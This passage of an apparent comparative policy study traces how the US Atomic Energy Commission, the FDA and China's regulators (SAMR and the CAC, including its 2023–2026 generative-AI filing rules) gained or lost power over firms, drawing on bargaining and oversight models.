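Private organisations also did most of the commission's work. Union Carbide ran the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, General Electric made plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The commissioners kept these contractors because hiring so many scientists and engineers directly would have caused long delays. The commission therefore depended on a few organisations even though it owned everything they worked with. It could replace a contractor only slowly, and General Electric was learning a technology that most of its competitors could not legally study.

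### What the armed services kept

Vandenberg's amendment let the military contest the commission's decisions as well as advise on them. The Secretaries of War and the Navy chose the members of the Military Liaison Committee, which the commission had to consult about weapons, fissionable material for military research and secrecy about weapons. If the committee thought a decision harmed the armed services, it could take its objection to the secretaries, and either of them could appeal to the president. The head of the commission's weapons division also had to be a military officer.

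The armed services were also the commission's main customer. Its first duty was to produce weapons to meet their requirements, and the president set the amount of fissionable material to be made each year. Civilian power had to wait because uranium was scarce, and any used in power reactors was unavailable to the weapons programme.

The clearest clash was over the hydrogen bomb. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, commissioner Lewis Strauss pressed for a crash programme to build this far more powerful weapon. Most of the other commissioners opposed it, as did the scientists on the commission's General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Military leaders and the commission's overseers in Congress supported it, and Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950. The commission then gained a huge new reactor complex in South Carolina and two more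 uranium plants. It grew much larger because it had lost the most important argument in its early history, which is another reason to distrust staff and budgets as measures of autonomy.

The military regained custody of finished weapons without a new law, because the Act had always let the president transfer them. Civilian custody therefore lasted only as long as presidents wanted it. *Atomic Shield* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972) describes the 1948 struggle over custody, in which Truman refused the military's request. Under Truman the commission kept almost the entire stockpile, partly because officials feared that the armed services might use the bombs too soon. From Eisenhower's presidency onward the military obtained nearly every weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, though it still needed presidential authority to use them.

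### An overseer that wanted more reactors

The same Act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from the same party. Every bill mainly about atomic energy went to the committee, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". It was the only joint committee that could recommend legislation. Much of the commission's work was secret, so other members of Congress could rarely check the committee's advice.

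The committee's powers grew with a 1963 amendment that required Congress to authorise all of the commission's spending in advance, on the committee's recommendation. The commission even had to submit a price guarantee for plutonium from private reactors to the committee and wait 45 days. We would expect an agency to have little autonomy when a single specialised overseer can read its files and recommend cuts to its budget.

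But the committee wanted atomic energy to succeed. In an account of its own work, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) said it had "expedited and supported" nuclear submarines, the hydrogen bomb, atomic power, food irradiation and a new type of reactor that breeds its own fuel. There were also personal ties, since Gordon Dean, who succeeded Lilienthal as chairman of the commission in 1950, had been McMahon's law partner (Power Magazine, *Too Dumb to Meter, Part 4*).

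The committee supported atomic energy more than it supported the commission. In 1949 one of its senior members, Bourke Hickenlooper, accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement" and put him through months of hearings, though the majority cleared him. In 1956 Democrats on the committee wanted the commission to build power reactors itself. Strauss, by then the commission's chairman, and President Eisenhower preferred to leave this to private companies. The Senate passed the Democrats' bill but the House blocked it, and Strauss kept his policy.

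Hammond and Knott's model fits this dispute well. The president and the leading Democrats on the committee wanted different policies, and neither could impose a new law alone, so the commission could stay with the president's policy. On the hydrogen bomb, the president and the committee agreed, so the commission had to give way. In both cases, the outcome depended on whether the committee agreed with the president, not on whether it was hostile to the commission.

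### Private companies enter the field

Companies that wanted to build reactors first needed the commission's permission to learn how reactors worked. In 1947 the commission let a group of industrialists look through its secret work for commercial possibilities. In 1950 Charles Thomas of the chemical company Monsanto proposed that his company build plants at its own expense to make both electricity and plutonium. Atomic electricity would cost more than electricity from coal, but selling plutonium to the government would cover the losses. The commission responded in January 1951 by granting security clearances to engineers from several companies to study its data.

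In June 1953 the Joint Committee held a month of hearings on private atomic power, with witnesses from 46 companies, organisations and government agencies. Industry wanted to participate but was not prepared to pay the full cost. The commission was then planning a reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, based on the navy's work on submarine propulsion. Westinghouse designed it, and a local utility, Duquesne Light, owned the turbines and bought the steam. The commission owned the reactor, as the law required, and paid for it because no private company would.

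A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 allowed companies to own reactors under licence. In a 1957 speech published by the Department of Justice, Attorney General Herbert Brownell described this as a move from government monopoly to free enterprise. But the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964 and leased it to the operators. The act also required construction permits and provided for hearings and judicial review (U.S. Congress, 1954). No power reactor could run without the commission's consent, but outsiders could now challenge its decisions.

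### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act made the commission responsible for both encouraging private nuclear power and keeping it safe. The bargaining model helps explain why this was difficult. An electric utility did not need a reactor, because it could build a coal plant. Suppose a reactor is worth 100 to the utility and the commission together, and a coal plant is worth 80 to the utility alone. The commission's share is then only 10, half the difference. If the commission also loses 20 whenever a utility gives up on nuclear power, because Congress expects it to get reactors built, its share falls to zero. It could still legally refuse a permit, but that would damage the programme it was supposed to promote.

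Congress had to make nuclear power more attractive before many companies would invest. In 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the industry's liability for a reactor accident to $560 million, with the government covering $500 million of that.

The commission's handling of a reactor near Detroit showed how the conflict could affect safety decisions. In 1956 a group of companies applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it uses. The commission's safety advisers reported that they did not yet have enough information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and at first withheld the report. Labour unions sued, but in 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for the commission, accepting its argument that it could settle the remaining safety questions before letting the plant operate. The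 secrecy had angered the Joint Committee, and Congress required the advisers' reports on reactor applications to be public from 1957.

Ten years after that victory, the commission lost a case over Calvert Cliffs, a nuclear plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their major decisions. The commission's rules let its licensing boards ignore these effects unless someone raised them, and the commission accepted other agencies' certificates on matters such as water quality. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission had to weigh the environmental costs itself, at every important stage, whether or not anyone objected. The commission rewrote its rules instead of appealing, and licensing slowed sharply.

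The Joint Committee could not protect the commission from a law that applied to every agency and had come through other committees. Senator Henry Jackson, one of the law's main sponsors, was a member of the Joint Committee. The court could also stop a licence without the agreement of the president or Congress, which does not fit the model in which overseers must act together. Opponents could already go to court under the 1954 Act, and the environmental law gave them grounds on which they could win.

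Doubts about reactor safety grew during long hearings in 1972 and 1973, when some of the government's own experts questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work. The Arab oil embargo of late 1973 then made energy research urgent. On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which split the Atomic Energy Commission in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took the laboratories and the weapons work. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*).

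Reformers in other fields still cite the split as a reason to separate promotion from regulation, but Congress also wanted to consolidate scattered energy research. A U.S. Senate committee's report on the bill listed that aim alongside better regulation. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974) names Chet Holifield as the lead sponsor in the House. Holifield had served on the Joint Committee since 1946 and was one of nuclear power's strongest supporters. He was hardly trying to punish the industry, and may well have thought that a separate regulator would give it more credibility.

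Holifield and several other senior members of the Joint Committee had retired by early 1977, when the House gave the committee's legislative powers to other committees. Congress abolished it later that year. The new regulator now answered to several committees, some of which had members who doubted nuclear power, and no longer had a committee whose main purpose was to promote its field.

### How much did the army's retreat matter?

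When the army gave up control, the commission received working plants, trained contractors and a stock of secrets that would have taken years to create. It might have received more if the handover had come earlier, because the project lost staff and momentum while waiting for legislation. The monopoly itself began under the army, and the May-Johnson bill would have given a commission similarly sweeping powers with a larger role for officers. The fight of 1946 therefore mainly decided who would run the monopoly, and companies would probably have faced much the same restrictions if the army had won.

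Later events also suggest that the commission's power over companies did not depend mainly on keeping the military out. The armed services gained custody of most of the weapons during the 1950s, but the commission did not lose authority over civilian reactors as a result. Its power over companies changed when Congress rewrote the statute in 1954, and again when a court applied the environmental law in 1971.

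Secrecy gave the government another means of control. Even a company willing to leave ownership to the government could not plan a reactor without clearance to read the data. This control was strongest while the United States was the only country with the bomb. The Soviet test of 1949 weakened the argument for secrecy, although its first effect was to give weapons even higher priority over civilian work.

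The absence of private firms probably explains why Congress could create this monopoly so easily. MITI's Special Measures bill, by contrast, met resistance from banks and manufacturers with businesses to protect. In 1946 hardly any American company had invested its own money in atomic power, and the companies with the most experience were gaining it as government contractors. But firms were absent partly because the law kept them out and partly because reactors were unprofitable. Cost seems to have mattered a good deal, since even companies eager to enter the field left the government to pay for the Shippingport reactor. Even without the ban on private ownership, the commission might have had the field nearly to itself until the mid-1950s, though Monsanto's offer in 1950 suggests that at least one company would have tried to enter sooner.

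## Medicines in the United States: an agency that gained after private certification ended and a disaster struck

The Atomic Energy Commission took over a field with hardly any private companies, whereas the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gained control of a drug industry that was already large and profitable. Nobody abolished the FDA's rivals. The doctors' association that vetted medicines voluntarily stopped doing so in 1955. Soon afterwards, the drug companies lost much of their goodwill in Congress, though they remained profitable.

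### The doctors' seal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main professional body for American doctors, created its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905. Simmons (1905), the editor of the association's journal, announced it in *Letter from Chicago*. The council was technically a committee on the journal's advertising, but it would also judge products that nobody had offered for advertisement. Doctors could look up approved products in a reference book. According to the chronology *Time Line*, a company earned the right to advertise by submitting evidence for its claims, which the council and outside experts reviewed.

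The council could withhold a listing and advertising space, but it could not stop a sale. Those penalties mattered to companies that sold through doctors, but much less to the makers of "patent medicines", who advertised to the public in newspapers. The AMA also asked other medical journals to refuse advertisements for products the council had not approved. *Advertising Unofficial Preparations*, a 1908 editorial, called the request unreasonable and predicted that many journals would ignore it.

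The council was partly a rival of the government, but its fifteen members included Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, and Lyman Kebler, who ran the department's drug laboratory. Their bureau later became the FDA.

The council's independence weakened as the AMA came to depend on the companies' money. After 1924, drug advertising paid for a growing share of the AMA's expenses, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*. In 1955 the AMA ended the seal programme, so advertisers no longer needed the council's approval, and the AMA's advertising income rose over the next few years. The council continued to advise doctors, but it had given up its only means of pressing companies for evidence.

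### Safety before sale

A federal law of 1906 banned false labels about a drug's ingredients and purity, and an amendment in 1912 banned false claims of a cure. Under both, a company could sell a drug first, and the government had to prove an offence afterwards. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The mixture killed 105 people, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*, and Congress responded with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company now had to apply to the FDA with evidence that a new drug was safe. It could sell the drug if the agency did not object within a period of at most 180 days.

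The 1938 law did not require evidence that a drug worked, but antibiotics became an exception. From 1945 the FDA had to certify that all penicillin products were effective as well as safe, and Congress later extended this requirement to other antibiotics. *Obsolete to Useful to Obsolete Once Again* (Maliha, 2018) traces how this provision governed the approval and production of antibiotics for decades.

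For other drugs, officials considered effectiveness as part of judging safety. Carpenter describes their reasoning in *Reputation and Power* (2010), his history of the FDA. They held that a drug could be safe only for an intended use, and only if it worked for that use. A poisonous cancer drug, for example, might be worth its risks if it shrank tumours, but no risk would be acceptable if it did nothing. In *Power to the People or to the Professionals* (2011), a review of the book, Melnick finds this history convincing.

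The FDA had little money to act on these ideas and was not equipped to replace the AMA's seal when the AMA dropped it in 1955. Tobbell reports in *Allied Against Reform* that a citizens' committee that year criticised the agency's lack of scientific skill and called for a budget three or four times as large and a thousand more field inspectors.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA the month before. She thought the evidence of safety was thin. The law would let the drug onto the market if the agency didn't act by a deadline, so she kept it off by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. She asked for more data after a British report of nerve damage,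 and later for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and in March 1962 Merrell withdrew the application, which Kelsey had never formally rejected.

Merrell had meanwhile given the tablets to more than a thousand American doctors as an experimental drug. This was legal because a company could distribute an unapproved drug to qualified investigators as long as it labeled the drug for investigational use.

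Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since December 1959. He was mainly concerned with high prices, and he argued that companies used exaggerated claims to sell minor variants of old drugs at a premium. By the summer of 1962 his bill had almost no chance of passing. In July the *Washington Post* made Kelsey famous with a story that, according to Carpenter, congressional staff had given the reporter to promote the legislation. Congress passed a revised bill in October. It had lost most of its provisions for lowering prices, as *Orphans in the Market* notes, but it greatly increased the FDA's authority over testing and approval.

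### No approval, no sale

After 1962 a company with a new drug had to get past the agency several times:

1. Before testing the drug on people, the company submitted its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trials. The FDA could halt the trials or order changes at any point.
2. The company tested the drug in three phases, usually starting with a few volunteers and ending with large groups of patients.
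3. It then applied for approval with "substantial evidence" that the drug was effective as well as safe.
4. Officials could approve the application, reject it or ask for more data. If they did nothing, the company could not sell the drug.
5. After approval, the company could advertise only the effects that the FDA had accepted, and had to summarise the side effects.

After the fourth step, delay by officials hurt the company, whereas under the 1938 law it had helped. Suppose a company expects a patented drug to earn $10 million a year. If an official asks for another year of trials, the company may lose $10 million, while the agency loses nothing. Arguing would probably take time too, so the company usually does better to run the trials. In the bargaining model, the company's outside option is what it can earn abroad, and the United States was the largest market.

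Companies therefore had reason to follow requests that no law required, much as Japanese firms followed administrative guidance. Congress had said little about what counted as a well-controlled trial. FDA scientists decided that it meant assigning patients at random to the drug or a placebo, with neither patient nor doctor knowing which. Carpenter calls this ability to define terms "conceptual power" and distinguishes it from the "gatekeeping power" to keep drugs off the market. Merck adopted the agency's methods, dropped many doubtful products early and got relatively quick approvals. The FDA was much more suspicious of Merrell's applications.

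The FDA also extended its reach through other institutions. It required hospitals and universities to set up boards to review research on human subjects, and there were eventually about 5,000 of these boards. The FDA checked their approvals but never their refusals, so a board that wanted to avoid trouble had reason to be strict. If the FDA disqualified a board, the whole institution could lose federal research money.

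Open disputes are better evidence of this power than routine compliance. The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale. One was Panalba, Upjohn's profitable combination of two antibiotics, and expert panels judged that there was no good evidence the combination was effective. The FDA moved to withdraw it, Upjohn went to court, and in 1970 a federal appeals court ruled for the agency.

### Was it the disaster or the agency's reputation?

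Carpenter argues that the FDA first built its standing with scientists, politicians and the public, and that officials then used disasters to win powers they had long wanted. The usual history instead treats each drug law as a response to a disaster. The 1938 bill had already stalled in Congress when the sulfanilamide deaths occurred. Most of the victims were African-American men who had taken the drug for venereal disease, but the agency drew attention to the death of a young white girl from Oklahoma. In 1962 the effectiveness requirement wrote into law what FDA scientists were already practising. Kelsey's caution also reflected the agency's choices, since FDA scientists had chosen her because she was the kind of demanding pharmacologist they wanted.

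The 1962 law supports Carpenter's account. It required proof that a drug was effective, but thalidomide did work as a sedative, and the existing safety rule had kept it off the American market. If Congress had only been reacting to the disaster, it could have tightened the rules on experimental drugs without adding an effectiveness requirement. That requirement came from Kefauver's hearings and the agency's own practice.

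The timing supports the view that the thalidomide disaster led Congress to act. Kefauver had worked on the drug industry for more than two years without getting a law passed, and Congress acted within three months of the newspaper story. Carpenter's account explains why officials had a plan ready and why Congress trusted them with it, but it gives little reason to think the bill would have passed in 1962 without thalidomide.

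Tobbell's evidence also casts doubt on the claim that the FDA had a strong reputation among scientists. In 1959 Louis Lasagna, a leading clinical pharmacologist, proposed that universities and companies jointly advise the government, partly because the agency lacked expertise. In 1962 a second citizens' committee again found the agency scientifically weak. The committees' findings are harder to dismiss than the criticism from industry leaders, who had an interest in calling the agency incompetent. The public may have regarded the FDA more highly than academic doctors did, or the agency may have been respected for a few people such as Kelsey.

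Shorter (2008), in *The liberal state and the rogue agency*, argues that from about 1955 the FDA set out to become a "regulatory giant" and campaigned against some safe and effective psychiatric drugs. Shorter thinks the agency did harm, while Carpenter's book takes no clear position on whether its regulation was excessive. Shorter and Carpenter agree that FDA officials were seeking more authority before thalidomide.

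The end of the AMA's seal programme probably helped the FDA less than either the disaster or the agency's own preparation. The FDA had begun judging the effectiveness of antibiotics ten years before the programme ended, and gained no new law until seven years afterwards. But the AMA's retreat weakened the case against the 1962 bill. Hugh Hussey, chairman of the AMA's board, told Congress that only a physician could judge whether a drug was effective for a particular patient. The AMA could not easily offer its own council as an alternative, because it had judged drugs collectively for fifty years and then stopped. The FDA's account of drug testing describes the agency as taking up standards that the AMA's council and two drug reference works had previously set voluntarily.

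The companies and doctors recovered some influence almost immediately. The manufacturers' association paid for a Commission on Drug Safety, whose members came about equally from industry and universities. It made 116 recommendations, including that the FDA consult outside experts more widely and that a permanent expert body advise the government. Tobbell argues that this alliance blocked shorter drug patents, compulsory prescribing of cheaper generic drugs and government control of all testing. Congress also dropped the extra money for a staff increase that President Kennedy had announced. The FDA could keep a drug off the market, but it had no power over the prices of drugs it approved.

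### Fewer new drugs

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to measure what the 1962 law cost patients. He counted new chemical entities (drugs with a single active ingredient not sold before) separately from other new products, which were mostly combinations of existing ingredients.

| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
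| New chemical entities | 39.0 | 42.0 | 43.5 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| Other new drugs | 303.0 | 351.5 | 239.3 | 120.0 | 68.8 |

Peltzman estimated how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. He assumed that companies wanted a larger stock of drugs when prescriptions and spending on doctors grew, and that each year they closed part of the gap between the stock they had and the stock they wanted. He fitted this model to data from 1948 to 1962 and projected it forward. It predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year after 1962. The actual figure was about 16, and he attributed the whole difference to the law.

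Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs would have been worth having. If companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as doctors learned from experience that it did not work. He compared changes in demand for drugs introduced before and after the law. He concluded that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones, with a net cost equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

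McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment on the study in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*. One common objection was that the industry had already made the easy discoveries, and the number of new chemical entities had indeed fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that fall, but it rests on only fifteen years of data. His comparison with Britain is more persuasive. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54 percent. If discoveries were simply running out, both countries should have seen a decline. Britain had begun reviewing drug safety by then, so the comparison is with lighter regulation rather than no regulation.

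Another reply was that the law had mainly removed trivial products. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), an advocacy text against the agency, cites a 1983 finding by the economists Henry Grabowski and John Vernon that the lost drugs were not mainly marginal ones.

The estimate of net cost is weaker than the count of new drugs. Peltzman assumed that doctors eventually notice when a drug does not work, but many patients would recover without treatment, and their doctors may credit the drug. Controlled trials exist largely because experience is a poor guide to whether a drug works. Peltzman also left safety to a separate study, so his figure does not include the benefit of any harmful drugs the law kept out.

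Even if Peltzman was wrong about the cost, the fall in new drugs suggests that the law changed what companies did. It also changed which companies developed new drugs. By 1976 a new drug cost an estimated $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, according to a 1985 article from the Cato Institute. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Those companies could afford the trials, and may have had less reason to object to a rule that kept smaller competitors out.

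### AIDS activists and the 1992 law

Patients who would have benefited from a drug that nobody developed did not know they had missed it, so they could not protest. But people with AIDS in the 1980s knew which experimental drugs they wanted and that they might die waiting for them. In October 1988 the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested more than 170 people. Delays had previously done the agency little harm, but now they damaged its reputation.

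The FDA had already begun to relax its requirements. In 1987 it approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, in less than four months, and made it easier for seriously ill patients to get experimental drugs outside trials. In 1992 it formally allowed earlier approval of some drugs based on indirect evidence, such as a laboratory measure, provided the company confirmed the benefit later. Carpenter thinks many of the attacks on the FDA were really aimed at the Reagan administration and overlooked this flexibility. He also sees AIDS as part of a longer change, in which patients' groups allied themselves with medical specialists. The National Cancer Institute, another federal agency, had also challenged the FDA's restrictions on testing cancer drugs.

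Drug companies had long complained about slow reviews, which the FDA blamed on a shortage of staff. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies fees and spend them on reviewing new drugs. In return, the agency accepted targets, such as deciding on most priority applications within six months and most others within twelve. The fees had to supplement funding from Congress rather than replace it. The agency hired hundreds of reviewers, and typical approval times fell from around two years to about one by the end of the decade.

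A company paid the fees whether or not the FDA approved its drug, so the fees did not let it buy an approval. Many patients also wanted quicker decisions, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard, speed alone does not demonstrate capture. But deadlines could affect the FDA's judgement. In 2008 Carpenter and two co-authors reported that drugs approved just before a deadline went on to have more safety problems than drugs approved at other times, though FDA staff disputed the data.

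The fees also strengthened the part of the agency that was already dominant. According to Melnick, the pharmacologists who approved drugs were reluctant to admit mistakes, and they outranked the epidemiologists who monitored the drugs afterwards. Until 2002 the agency could not use the fees to monitor drugs already on sale. It approved Merck's arthritis drug Vioxx in 1999 and responded cautiously as evidence grew that the drug caused heart attacks. Merck itself withdrew Vioxx in 2004.

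Carpenter judged that the FDA's power had declined noticeably by 2010, and listed the fees it charges drug companies among several possible causes, without settling on one. These fees now fund most of its review of new drugs, under a law that Congress must renew every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its review targets with the industry. If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would lose much of its reviewing staff, and companies would wait longer for permission to sell their drugs.

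## China and Russia: when rulers break the largest firms, who gains?

The agencies that moved against China's largest technology companies from 2020, and against the Russian oil company Yukos from 2003, had in effect one overseer, the ruler. The FDA, by contrast, answered to a president and a Congress that often disagreed, and American drug companies could take it to court. In Hammond and Knott's model, an agency with one overseer may gain power over firms without gaining independence from that overseer, as South Korea's planners did after Park arrested businessmen in 1961.

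### From Ant's share sale to Didi's fine

In November 2020 Ant Group, the payments and lending affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong and expected to raise more than $34 billion, a world record. On 24 October Jack Ma, who had founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, told a conference that Chinese banks had a pawnshop mentality and criticised their regulators. On 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned him. Draft rules published the same day would have made online lenders fund at least 30 percent of the loans they made jointly with banks, but Ant kept only about 2 percent of its loans on its own books. The next day the Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Xi Jinping, China's leader, had personally ordered the halt.

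The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which enforces competition law, acted next. Its officials raided Alibaba in December 2020, and in April 2021 it fined the company 18.228 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for making merchants choose between its platform and its competitors'. The fine was 4 percent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator imposes penalty on Alibaba Group over monopoly conduct* (2021). Oxford Law Blogs (2021) suggests that SAMR used the Anti-Monopoly Law because it allowed the most severe penalty, up to 10 percent of annual sales. The e-commerce law also covered this conduct but capped fines at 2 million yuan.

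SAMR published a letter of administrative guidance with the fine, which it had never done before, and required Alibaba to report on its compliance for three years. Two days after the fine, the central bank and other financial regulators ordered Ant to reorganise. The next day, SAMR and other agencies called in 34 internet companies and gave them a month to correct their practices and promise publicly to obey the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Record-breaking antitrust fine*. SAMR gained its new authority afterwards. In November 2021 the government raised the rank of its antimonopoly bureau and gave it more staff. A 2022 amendment increased the maximum fine for an unreported merger from 500,000 yuan to 10 percent of sales if the merger harmed competition.

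Didi, China's main ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021 and raised about $4.4 billion. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had reportedly urged it to wait but had no clear power to stop it. On 2 July the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of Didi, and two days later it ordered app stores to remove the company's app. Within days it also proposed requiring any company with personal data on more than a million users to pass a review before listing abroad, and the rule took effect in February 2022. Foreign investors had been a source of money outside the Chinese state's control, and companies covered by the rule now needed the CAC's consent to reach them through a foreign listing.

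In July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for 16 violations of three laws, according to Bird & Bird's *Cybersecurity China*. Two of those laws, on data security and personal information, came into force after the review began. The personal information law made a fine of this size possible, so the CAC finished the case with a much larger penalty available than when it started. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022) puts the fine at more than 4 percent of Didi's annual revenue, close to that law's maximum of 5 percent.

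### Slack, zeal and retreat

The legal scholar Angela Zhang explains this burst of activity in *High Wire* (2024) by what officials stand to gain or lose. Enforcement is lax at first because China's leaders want growth, the companies know their business better than the regulators do, and an official who damages a successful company takes a risk for little reward. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang argues that this lax enforcement let the large companies gain so much market power that changing the market will now be extremely difficult.

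When the leaders show displeasure, the incentives reverse, and agencies compete to show loyalty and claim jurisdiction first. Nobody wants to tell the leaders that a campaign is going too far, so it continues until the damage to growth is obvious and the leaders order the agencies to pull back.

Zhang's earlier book, *Chinese Antitrust Exceptionalism* (2021), describes similar rivalry in competition policy. Three agencies shared antitrust enforcement until SAMR was created in 2018. One was the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, whose price officials took up antitrust cases as the government relaxed price controls. Zhang also found that companies rarely challenged these agencies in court, because officials had wide discretion over penalties and the companies would have to deal with them again. MITI had similar power over firms because they would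 need dollars from it the following year.

The government began to retreat in March 2022, after Chinese technology shares had lost more than a trillion dollars in value. A committee under Vice-Premier Liu He called for predictable regulation and an early end to the campaign, and Hong Kong's technology index rose 22 percent in a day. Didi's app returned to app stores in January 2023. That July, the financial regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan and announced that most of the problems were solved.

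Officials who tightened rules at the wrong time could lose their jobs. In December 2023, China's video game regulator proposed limits on spending in online games, and the two largest game companies lost about $80 billion in market value. Reuters reported that the official responsible had lost his post within two weeks, and the draft rules disappeared from the agency's website in January.

The Didi case is better evidence of rivalry than the Ant case. If the leadership had followed a single plan, it could have stopped Didi's listing beforehand, as it had stopped Ant's. Its failure to do so makes more sense if agencies disagreed or did not share what they knew until the CAC acted alone. But agencies held the meeting with the 34 companies jointly, so they were not competing at every step. Zhang's theory also explains the order of events better than their timing, because it doesn't specify how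 much slack or damage leaders tolerate before changing course.

Her account also corrects the oversight model, which assumes that the overseer knows what the agency is doing. Even an agency with a single overseer has some freedom while that overseer is busy with other things. It has the least freedom during a campaign, although that is when it looks most active to outsiders.

### How the internet regulator came to register AI

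The CAC's growth started well before the attack on the large companies. The government set up its predecessor in 2011 to oversee online content, and Xi reorganised it in 2014. It is both a government agency and the staff office of a Communist Party commission that Xi chairs, so a ministry that argues with it is challenging Xi's own office. The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 extended its work to network and data security. The fall of the companies cannot explain these early gains, although it may explain why later ones met so little resistance.

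The power of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) over AI grew out of its control of content. Rules on recommendation algorithms, which decide what users see, took effect in March 2022, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. Rules on synthetic images, sound and text followed in January 2023. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the CAC proposed rules for generative AI that would have made providers responsible for the accuracy of their training data.

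The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued the final version of its *Provisional Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) with six other bodies, including the economic planning agency and the science and industry ministries. The final version required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted companies and laboratories that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. The agencies responsible for growth probably insisted on some of this, and the CAC did not gain control over research.

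Providers whose services could influence public opinion have to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice this works as a licence:

1. The company tests its model. Under a technical standard of February 2024, it keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it ought not to answer.
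2. The company files the algorithm with the national CAC and the service with the provincial office, a "dual filing" that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cybersecurity 2026*.
3. The national CAC adds accepted services to a public list.
4. Another company that builds an app on a listed model registers it with the local office, and has to display the model's name and number to users.

| Date | Services filed | Apps registered |
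|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The latest figures come from a 20 November notice by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 2024 figures are from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and the 2025 figures are from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The figures count neither models nor companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. They also leave out refusals and withdrawn applications, so they are poor evidence of how strict the CAC is. The list grew by about two-thirds in ten months, which suggests that most determined applicants get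 through.

Apple's experience is better evidence of a chokepoint. Its AI features reached American iPhones in October 2024, but China approved them for iPhones only in July 2026, and Apple registered them for tablets and laptops that November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). By then Apple had trained a model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's help. The search for a partner and the trade dispute between the United States and China may explain part of the delay, but Apple could not offer the service to Chinese users without approval.

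### The rules of 2026

Enforcement became much more active in 2026. In April the CAC began a campaign against AI products that had skipped filing or registration, among other offences. Its first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗？*, a guide to the filing rules. A revised Cybersecurity Law had already taken effect in January. It added AI safety to the main statute and tied penalties to the harm done, but it lets authorities reduce or waive penalties for companies that correct their mistakes, according to Mondaq's *Checking In, Checking Out*.

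The CAC and four other departments also issued rules for AI services that imitate human personalities, which took effect on 15 July. ByteDance and Alibaba shut down the personalised agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, that day. The firms appear to have given up the product because of the rules, though an analyst quoted in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) thought weak commercial prospects were also a reason. ByteDance referred only to a product adjustment.

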